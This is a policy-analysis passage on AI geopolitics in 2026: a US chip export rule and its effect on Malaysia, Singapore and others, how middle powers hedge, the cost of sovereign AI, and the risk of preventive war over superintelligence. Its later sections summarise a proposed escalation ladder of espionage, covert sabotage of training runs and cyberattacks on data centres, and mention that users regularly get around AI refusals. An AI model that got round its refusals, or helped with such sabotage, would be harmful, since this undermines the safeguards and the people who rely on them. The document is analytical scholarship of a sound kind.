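Under the review policies described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the UAE got easier terms than Singapore. For the five countries, BIS will consider how effective each government's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). This gives the five governments a reason to tighten their laws, but BIS has not said how much tightening would get a country off the list.

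The rule also stops foreign factories from relying on their own declarations to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi. The change also affects friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel can't use the simplest route to approval and face immediate disruption.

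### One Malaysian operator

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 8,000 H100s in two linked data centres in Johor and rents 5,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its parent is. At 16,000 TPP per chip, it has access to 80 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. Splitting the chips between the two data centres makes no difference, because BIS counts sites that share work as one system. It counts unlinked sites separately, so a tenant could rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be enough to answer users' questions but a poor way to train a large model.

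The operator has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to keep serving the tenant. If it continues without one, it faces "future export restrictions" and would probably find it hard to buy replacement chips.

The operator's original shipment may also have needed a licence that nobody applied for. BIS now says that the older controls always covered chips bought for a site where a Chinese company was the main remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the compute. The operator's tenant uses 62.5 percent. BIS wants companies in this position to report themselves, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends talking to a lawyer before doing so, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about earlier deployments as contestable.

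The operator needs a licence to expand with new chips because it is in Malaysia and is not American. Its supplier must also obtain evidence of how the operator checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator refuses, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The checks cover more than the customer named in the contract, so a Singaporean start-up that rents chips to train a model for a company in Beijing also counts towards the limit.

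The tenant might try an exemption for chips used only in commercial recommender systems, which rank videos or products for users. These chips don't need this licence if the supplier files a report. Programs that generate text, images or code don't qualify. The exemption could matter a great deal because DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites with probable Chinese tenants, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that has a leading short-video platform and that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. An American official would have to establish whether a chip in Johor was being used to rank videos or train a language model. Katten also points out that the rule's introduction contradicts its text by suggesting that the exemption for existing sites lasts only 90 days.

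If the operator gives up its Chinese tenant, it can rent the 5,000 chips to a Malaysian bank without a licence, if one wants them. A nearby American competitor would also need a licence to serve the Chinese tenant above the limit, but it would not need one to buy new chips for other customers.

### How the five countries responded

Malaysia has more to lose than the others. Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said on 25 November that Malaysia "will comply" and was discussing the rule with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centre operators not to host companies that the United States had blacklisted. Operators will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, a requirement the trade minister announced before the rule came out, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysian officials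 said that only two of the three blacklisted companies Washington had called Malaysian were Malaysian.

The bank CIMB estimates that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027 in the worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of current construction is postponed. The economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so the country as a whole can absorb the loss, but individual builders may not be able to. Data centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. Lenders had put some deals on hold even before the rule appeared, because nobody could tell them when the chips would arrive.

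Singapore, which also opened talks with Washington, has less capacity at stake but faces a greater risk to its reputation as a trusted hub. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes an industry adviser, Matthias Hendrichs, who expects the rule to hurt traders that buy servers in Singapore and ship them on, as well as telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects that want to own their chips. Organisations that rent from American cloud companies will be less affected. The rule therefore makes it easier to depend on an American provider than to own the equipment, although sovereign AI projects are meant to reduce that dependence.

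The other three have weaker laws or less scrutiny. Thailand has not fully implemented its framework for controlling sensitive exports, and Indonesia has no dedicated framework. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the rule could push both countries to fill these gaps. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since most reported diversion went through South-East Asia. Fedasiuk guesses that Washington worried about Brazil's growing data centre industry and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

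Analysts at the brokerage CGS International expect slower AI investment into 2027, mainly in Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. They expect demand from local businesses and governments to keep other data centre projects going.

### China's response and the first effects

Beijing condemned the rule and promised steps to protect its "legitimate interests" days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Fedasiuk notes that Beijing is in an awkward position because it maintains that Chinese developers don't smuggle chips or depend on foreign compute, and retaliating would suggest that the rule had hurt them.

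There are early signs that Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips. Reuters reported that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed releases for this reason. Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had been one of the best examples of Chinese independence from US chips. In July it reportedly finished a 1-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and switched part of it on (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). If the reports of the delays and the data centre are both right, Z.ai's own site had not yet replaced the computing capacity it rented.

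How long the rule delays Chinese companies depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would add a little more than a month to the time they need to reach a given amount of compute in large clusters. Stopping half of all rented compute would delay them by five to six months. The gap between American and Chinese models would probably grow by less, because Chinese developers can learn from American models already on the market. BIS can also weaken the rule by granting licences freely or reading the recommender exemption broadly. ChinaTalk doubted that Commerce would be strict because Huang had returned to Nvidia with Trump's help.

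BIS has been strict with at least one set of requests. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, almost as much compute as ChinaTalk's estimate of all rented frontier capacity. The bureau returned the applications without a decision, according to documents the House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November. The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still legally rent them there, though American cloud companies may not want the political trouble.

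Chinese developers are looking for substitutes among both Chinese and US chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's. Others are buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a desktop chip that US rules still allow. In early tests, ByteDance and others found that large clusters of these chips could train small models. Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of them, but Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. Nvidia was developing a server rack to hold 256 of the chips but has paused the work until it hears from Washington and Beijing.

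## How other governments accommodate, resist and hedge, 2025–2026

Malaysia and Singapore had only days to respond to the American chip rule of November 2026, and both cooperated. Governments with more time and money have tried to become harder to pressure. The EU plans its own cloud services and chip factories but has also joined Pax Silica, the American supply chain group. Canada is buying a stake in a domestic AI developer and looking for partners. India works with Washington on supply chains while speaking for developing countries on AI rules. Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Brazil have joined China's AI organisation without giving up American technology. None of these last six can yet make its own leading AI chips.

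### The European Union

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. The Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines technological sovereignty as the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while buying from more suppliers and resisting foreign interference, and it rules out decoupling.

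Europe starts from a weak position because foreign companies supply more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Three American companies hold over 70 percent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

The Commission estimates that Europe needs an extra €120 billion for semiconductors, about €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and another €100 billion for cloud and AI programmes. The total is €420 billion over roughly ten years. Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy* reports that about €30 billion of the chip money would pay for one leading-edge factory. The Commission wants private investors to pay for most of the data centres. The big American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone.

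On 30 July the EU invited proposals for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres that it hopes will attract €20 billion, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Each must have at least as much computing power as 75,000 advanced AI chips. If these were H100s, a gigafactory of the minimum size would draw about 105 megawatts. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is nearly ten times as large.

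The main legal change would come from the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal that aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also make public authorities assess how badly a foreign government could disrupt or spy on a cloud service before they buy it. The answer determines which of four levels of protection they need. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* describes them:

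- Level 1 keeps data storage and processing in the EU.
- Level 2 adds proof of independence from foreign countries and openness about software suppliers.
- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, though the Commission can recognise foreign providers.
- Level 4 allows no foreign interference anywhere in the software supply chain.

A town that wants to put its library catalogue online would probably need level 1, which Amazon can meet with data centres in Europe. A health authority might need a higher level, because a sudden loss of patient records could threaten public order. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, the Commission assumes that about 70 percent of existing public workloads would fall under level 1 and that only about 1 percent of public services need level 4.

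Some critics think the proposal is too soft and others think it is impossible, and both could be right because they are criticising opposite ends of its scale of independence requirements. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* notes that buyers could stay with American companies if the alternatives cost disproportionately more, and that only 15 of the 120 points in a tender purely favour European bidders. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that no major cloud or AI provider can credibly promise the independence that the highest levels demand.

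The cost is also disputed. A study by the think tank ECIPE puts it at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's highest estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. Private companies would bear up to €80 billion of the total, chiefly if the Commission used a power to extend the rules to sectors such as banking and energy. The remaining €35 billion is about twice the Commission's highest estimate.

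The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law, and the EU aims to adopt it in late 2027. On 11 November, the European Parliament's lead negotiators presented a draft report that calls for accredited auditors to prevent "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

On the day the Commission presented its package, the member states' representatives approved joining Pax Silica, Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reported. France had held out for clearer terms, and some governments feared that the US would try to divide them. Several governments had already moved ahead on their own, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, so joining as a bloc limited the damage to European unity.

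The EU gave up little by signing. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that the declaration is not legally binding and does not change the EU's export controls, investment screening or regulation. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions. The EU had made a larger concession in its 2025 trade deal with the US, under which it is to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

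Nine days after the package appeared, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The Commission signed Pax Silica anyway and announced it on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to sovereignty. Signing is a reasonable way to hedge, since the European alternatives will take years to build and the EU needs American chips in the meantime. But each chip purchase also gives European companies more reason to keep using American hardware.

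### Canada

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for cooperation between middle powers. In *Principled and pragmatic* (Carney, 2026), a speech at Davos on 20 January, he told the others that they were "not powerless" against the great powers. His government's AI strategy, released on 4 June, proposes a coalition of democracies that would pool research, talent, compute and purchasing, according to AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

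Canada first tried to regulate AI through a general bill, which its UN ambassador, David Lametti, describes as "edging more towards the European model". The bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* says the government now builds domestic capacity, legislates against specific harms and forms coalitions on particular issues.

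Canada's AI for All strategy adds C$700 million to a fund that helps smaller companies pay for domestic computing power, and provides C$500 million to buy stakes in promising AI firms (Aydogan, 2026, *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs*). In the budget of 5 November, the government promised Canadian companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity. According to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), the government will attract private builders by covering some of their risk and committing to buy capacity.

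Canada's largest bet on a single company is Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells AI systems to businesses and governments. On 29 October Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Nvidia is also investing, so the company Canada is backing as an alternative to American AI will have the American supplier of its main type of chip as a shareholder.

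The coalition has so far consisted mostly of Germany. Cohere agreed to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and Outlook India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk* values the combined company at about $20 billion. Canada and Germany are also putting up to C$150 million and €100 million into LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). BetaKit's *Your must-read Canada Investment Summit summary* reported that in September the EU invited Canada to become an associate member and Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body modelled on the one that monitors the financial system. Neither idea has produced shared chips or joint purchasing.

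Critics say the plans are too small. Jeremie Harris, head of the company Gladstone AI, said in BTPM's *Carney unveils 'AI for All,' a $2 billion push into AI infrastructure* (2026) that the 850 megawatts Canada proposed for 2030 was less than a fiftieth of what American companies would have within two years. Meta alone is investing C$13 billion in one data centre in Alberta. Canada does not need to match that to protect its hospitals and tax records. The Council on Foreign Relations raises a more serious objection, that money the government spends on owning computers is not available for helping companies use AI.

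### India

India has committed itself less than Canada or the EU. It belongs to Pax Silica and stayed out of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In March 2024, its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees (some $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission, much of it to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to computing power.

Tran argues that India's influence comes from shaping how other governments describe the problem. As host of the G20 in 2023, India moved the discussion from security towards development and inclusion, and that language was used in later negotiations. The declaration of the AI summit India hosted in February 2026 has the same emphasis. The EU endorsed it because AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity" (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026).

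This gives India some influence over wording, but not yet over chips or models. Its position in American supply chains may be more useful, since the US government now wants it as a partner.

### Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Brazil

Governments can join WAICO, a Chinese organisation, without giving up much, as three of its founding members show. Kazakhstan is also one of the first partners in OpenAI's education programme. Indonesia hosts data centres on the island of Batam that use American chips. Brazil has its own binding rules on general-purpose AI, so it has accepted neither the American nor the Chinese approach to regulation.

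GPPi expects Washington to direct much of its AI exports programme at large markets where Chinese technology companies are already strong, and names Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The theory of leverage predicts that countries sought by both the US and China will get better prices and loans than countries sought by only one. Kazakhstan has a much smaller market and can expect less.

In November Washington imposed licence requirements on chips for Indonesia and Brazil, which signed the WAICO agreement, and for Singapore, a member of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan and South Africa also signed the WAICO agreement but didn't face the new requirement, so the pattern doesn't fit punishment for joining. The size of a country's data centre industry and the risk of Chinese tenants explain the list better than its memberships do.

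| Government | Depends on | Conceded | Is building |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | American cloud companies and AI chips | Planned purchases of at least $40 billion of US chips; non-binding membership of Pax Silica | Gigafactories, chip factories and rules for sovereign clouds |
| Canada | American cloud companies and AI chips | No formal concession; Nvidia is investing in Cohere | A national developer, domestic data centres and joint projects with Germany |
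| India | American AI chips and frontier models | Membership of Pax Silica | Subsidised computing power and a leading role among developing countries |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI for AI in education | Little, since WAICO imposes no rules on its members | Access to Chinese training and suppliers |
| Indonesia | American chips, partly for foreign tenants | Licences for new chips, without its agreement | Access to Chinese training and suppliers |
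| Brazil | American chips | Licences for new chips, without its agreement | Its own AI rules, and access to Chinese training and suppliers |

### Whether a country can stay in the middle

Anton Leicht argues in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) that these governments' freedom to maneuver depends on what the great powers think they are competing for. If Washington and Beijing treat AI as a weapon and share it only with a trusted circle, a middle power has to align with one of them and earn its place by being hard to replace and good at preventing leaks. If they treat AI more like oil, a country with enough revenue can buy from both.

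Leicht thinks a middle power faces its hardest choice when the United States restricts access to its best technology while China gives away something slightly worse. The government must then choose between expensive access to frontier technology and a cheaper alternative that lags behind. If it chooses China and the American technology later proves vital for security, it may not be able to switch.

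By late 2026 the world resembled this case, but the choice was less stark than Leicht feared. A ministry can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips without being on friendly terms with Beijing. Governments face hard choices over large chip orders and over models with strong hacking abilities, which Washington restricts to organisations it trusts.

Leicht also claims that middle powers control none of the resources that matter most: compute, model weights and access to advanced systems. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* is more hopeful. It notes that countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members hold important links in the AI supply chain, and proposes that they form a club to share costs. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) likewise describes ASML's machines as no less vital than Nvidia's chips.

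These links are hard to use as threats, even for the countries that own them. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying TSMC, Europe would also lose its source of advanced chips. The threat would be most credible if several countries made it together and limited it to, for example, new machines for American factories. Countries have not tried this, and EU members needed guarantees of unity before they would sign a non-binding declaration.

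Tran suggests that middle powers could also act as brokers who certify AI models for both sides. Singapore published a governance framework for companies in 2019, which industry groups have since used as a template. South Korea won American exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China, which gave the companies time to plan, but in mid-2025 American officials signalled that they might revoke the exemptions.

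Tran examines only three countries and does not claim that their governments followed these strategies deliberately. The events of 2026 suggest that brokers have less influence over models than Tran's theory implies. Washington relied on its own testers when it restored Anthropic's models, and Singapore's reputation as a careful regulator did not exempt it from chip licences. Brokerage may work better for chips, because licence decisions depend partly on how well a country enforces export controls. Reliable checks on who rents a data centre's chips could therefore be very useful to a government in South-East Asia.

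The most serious objection to hedging is that it works only as long as the great powers tolerate it. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to a state and Chinese AI is worth 60, while using both is worth 115, because cheap Chinese models can do the routine work. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance each year that Washington cuts off supply, but no such risk from Beijing. The expected values are

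using both: 0.9 × 115 + 0.1 × 60 = 109.5

American only: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Chinese only: 60

A state that is free to choose uses both American and Chinese suppliers. If each power threatens to leave unless the state drops the other, the state chooses the United States, which is worth 90 to it, over China, which is worth 60. It ends up 19.5 worse off than if it had kept both, and it loses its protection against a cut-off. It would choose China only if the chance of an American cut-off rose above 40 percent. A supplier that often interrupts access therefore makes states less likely to accept its demand for exclusivity.

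The closest precedent for pressure to choose between American and Chinese AI is the US campaign against Huawei. States that relied on American military protection were the most likely to reject the company. Neither the US nor China has yet made every partner choose on AI. The US government bars Chinese models from the AI packages it promotes, but customers can still use them elsewhere. WAICO does not ask its members to give up American suppliers. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" would have been a step towards exclusivity.

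### What each kind of sovereignty costs

Governments use "sovereign AI" to describe projects whose costs differ by a factor of thousands. The cheapest is running an existing model. Just storing Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, takes 35 H100s, which would cost about $875,000 at the price of roughly $25,000 each that CSIS used in 2025. Serving a whole ministry would take more GPUs, plus servers and staff, but most governments could afford it. A smaller model would cost far less.

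Owning data centres on a large scale is a different matter. The telecoms company Bell plans a 1.2-gigawatt AI hub in Saskatchewan for C$52.5 billion, according to Gowling WLG. That is

52.5 ÷ 1.2 ≈ C$44 billion per gigawatt

At this rate the 500 megawatts in Canada's budget would cost about C$22 billion. The government had committed about C$2 billion to compute, so private companies must supply most of the money, and they will want paying customers.

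Training frontier models costs the most, because a developer must keep paying for new training runs to stay at the frontier. Cohere's promise of C$1.7 billion (about US$1.2 billion) has to last until 2030, while the big American cloud companies planned to invest more than that on an average day in 2026. The National reports that Mistral, the leading French developer, has raised $3.5 billion for data centres. Mistral could build a good cluster with that, but would need to raise similar sums repeatedly to keep pace.

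| Aim | Rough cost | What it protects against | What still depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model | About $1 million in chips for one of the largest | A developer or government withdrawing a model | Newer models and replacement chips |
| Owning large data centres | About C$44 billion per gigawatt | A foreign cloud company closing an account | Chips, repairs and export licences |
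| Training frontier models | Over $1 billion per run by 2027, plus the computers | Losing access to the best foreign models | Chips, and enough customers to pay for the next model |

The European Council on Foreign Relations says catching up with the leaders is probably too expensive for any one middle power. It suggests that middle powers share the cost and bet on different approaches, such as AI for robots, where today's leaders may have less of an advantage. LawZero is a small bet on a different approach. Such research could succeed cheaply or fail altogether, so it can't replace a working model that a government controls today.

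For most governments, the cheapest option is also the best value because it would keep basic services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. Larger data centres make sense where private companies would use them anyway. A country that tries to train its own frontier models is mostly paying for skills and prestige, unless it can share the cost or sell the models abroad.

### Public opinion

Voters will influence how much governments spend on this, and many trust neither superpower. Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median across countries was 53 percent for the EU, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

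The survey took place before the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the founding of WAICO, which may have changed opinions of both powers. The EU's lead also has limited practical value, because people who trust it to regulate AI do not necessarily want to buy European products. But it may help European providers sell "sovereign" services at a higher price. Trust in national governments varied more widely. In India, 89 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI, as did 74 percent in Indonesia, so leaders in both countries have public support for writing their own rules instead of adopting those of Washington, Beijing or Brussels.

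## Escalation risks of pressure and of restraint

Middle powers can protect themselves from a leading power by finding other suppliers. The United States and China can also attack each other, and both have nuclear weapons. Political scientists have long argued that a state has the most reason to start a war when it expects to become much weaker soon. If officials in Beijing came to believe that AI would give the United States overwhelming power, American pressure could be most dangerous if it succeeded in holding China back. Restraint also has risks, because a rival may use the extra time or chips to overtake the leader, or may conclude that the leader will keep giving way.

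### Why a declining state may fight now

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, or they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this lack of trust can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other, when power shifts fast enough between them.

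A rising state would like to promise its declining rival a decent share of future benefits, and the rival would like to accept. But once the rising state is dominant, it has no reason to keep the promise, and no court can enforce it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, notes that both states know this in advance. The declining state may therefore fight while its odds are still good.

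The following case is illustrative. Two states share benefits worth 1 in each of ten periods. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting costs the declining state 0.5. If it fights now, at even odds, it can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5

If it waits one period, its odds fall to 10 percent, and a war over the nine remaining periods is worth only

0.1 × 9 − 0.5 = 0.4

To prevent a war now, the rising state can give its declining rival everything at stake in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, it only has to match the 0.4 that the rival could then get by fighting. Powell explains in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a state with all the bargaining power can't credibly promise more than this. The declining state can therefore get at most 1.4 by waiting, and it attacks because it expects more from fighting now.

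The declining state would keep the peace if it believed a guarantee of 0.4 in each of the nine later periods, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6. The rising state would keep 5.4, more than the 4.5 it could expect from a war with equal losses on both sides. Both sides prefer the guarantee to war, but if a broken promise would leave the declining state with the 0.4 from a late war, it must be at least 97 percent sure the promise will hold. With a guarantee of 0.5 per period, 76 percent would be enough.

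The losses from war matter as much as trust. If fighting caused the declining state losses greater than 4, it would wait even without a guarantee, because a war now would be worth less than the first period alone. A nuclear war would cause losses far above that threshold, but an act of sabotage might cause very small ones.

American chip controls can contribute to a shift of this kind. In 2022 the Biden administration set out to keep as large a lead as possible, which in effect told Beijing that China's position would get worse. China's best source of leverage, its rare earths, may not last either. Since China restricted them in 2025, other countries have been looking for new sources, which gives Beijing a reason to use its leverage before it weakens.

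### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. It considers a state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Success could let that state dominate all others, and losing control of the AI would endanger everyone, so rivals have reason to stop the project either way. The paper argues that each state will hold back because it expects its rivals to stop it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

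They propose a ladder of escalation:

1. Spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors think the fourth step is probably unnecessary, because a large data centre is so hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

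*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable. Each side would make its escalation ladder known, so that the other doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. The two sides would also reach an understanding not to fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Large data centres would be far from cities, and inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary chatbot services. To protect commercial secrets, an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complies.

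*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that this will last, since AI could greatly improve surveillance and cyber defence. If projects became hard to hack or infiltrate, deterrence would depend on threats to fire missiles at them, which the authors consider dangerously unstable.

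It is also unclear when a state should act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI models improve step by step, and the same chips can train a frontier model or answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds among the problems with no purely technical solution. Covert sabotage, which they also describe, is easier to hide because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. A developer whose run fails for ordinary reasons could also suspect an attack, and its government might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

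### Whether AI would bring a decisive advantage

MAIM and the fear of preventive war both rest on the idea that AI could make one state overwhelmingly strong. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that finds hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They also describe a lesser form of dominance, in which a cyberweapon destroys a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces intact.

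*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Fearon expects countermeasures to thwart even weapons designed by a superintelligence. Others think spies would soon end any lead. New designs also have to be procured and manufactured before they change a military balance. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to be confident of destroying or stopping almost all of that power's nuclear weapons, because a few that got through could kill millions.

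A mistaken fear can still cause a war. In the illustrative case, suppose the declining state is unsure whether its odds will collapse or stay even. It attacks if it puts the chance of collapse above about 14 percent. Expert scepticism therefore does little to prevent an attack when the attacker expects to lose little, but it does much more when the attack could lead to nuclear war.

Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war over AI is unlikely for now. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also worry about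 Taiwan, which is already disputed and makes many of the world's advanced chips.

### When both sides would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses game theory to model when two states would choose to stop developing superintelligence. In the model, each state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone. The outcome depends on how large the leader's advantage is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

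| Outcome | Leader | Laggard | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear catastrophe so much that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to | Same | Both prefer a joint pause but fear being cheated |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
| Preemption | Races | Races | The two are close, and each fears losing more than catastrophe |

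A calculation much simpler than the paper's model shows why the gap between winning and losing matters. Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise guarantees a win, while pausing guarantees a loss. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the state races unless it considers a catastrophe more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If losing were worth 0.5, because the winner treated the loser decently, that threshold would fall to about 2.3.

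Roussel and colleagues see limited room for a joint pause at present, but expect more room as fear of losing control grows. The result depends heavily on the 15 percent figure, which they took from surveys in which researchers guessed about something that has never happened. The model also treats each government as a single actor with two choices. The insight about the prize holds despite these simplifications. A leader who could promise not to exploit its victory would give its rival less reason to race or to attack.

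### How a leader could make restraint believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could promise restraint. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another state's survival, even with AI that would make this easy. Restraint is narrower than deferential influence because it doesn't require selling the rival chips or sharing models with it.

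They identify two obstacles. The first, the *power-shift problem*, is that a penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a country that AI has made immensely rich and strong. The second, the *type-shift problem*, is that intentions change, because voters replace leaders and power can corrupt those who stay. Beijing has reason to take the second problem seriously after Washington's repeated reversals on chip exports.

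A state can back a promise with four kinds of cost, which scholars of international relations call costly signals.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Weakness for a dominant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | It may no longer need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressive state would also pay, to buy time |
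| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | The same |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | Assets held by a third party | The sum must outweigh the gains from domination |

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's models to show that a sunk cost can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one, because the aggressive state gains even more than the restrained one from avoiding an early war. In their basic model, tying hands with a promise works only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

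A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further and make the threatening action very hard or impossible. American developers could build AI that lacks the ability to design decisive weapons, or that refuses to help with them no matter who asks. But users regularly get around refusals, and AI that is good at science may invent useful weapons without anyone asking for one. The guarantee would also have to hold for every later model the AI helps build. And Beijing would need proof that the systems it knows about comply and that no secret ones exist, which might require it to track much of the compute in the United States.

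For the near future, the authors suggest combining weaker measures:

- Regular talks could show whether Beijing believes American assurances.
- Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.
- The Pentagon could give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI.

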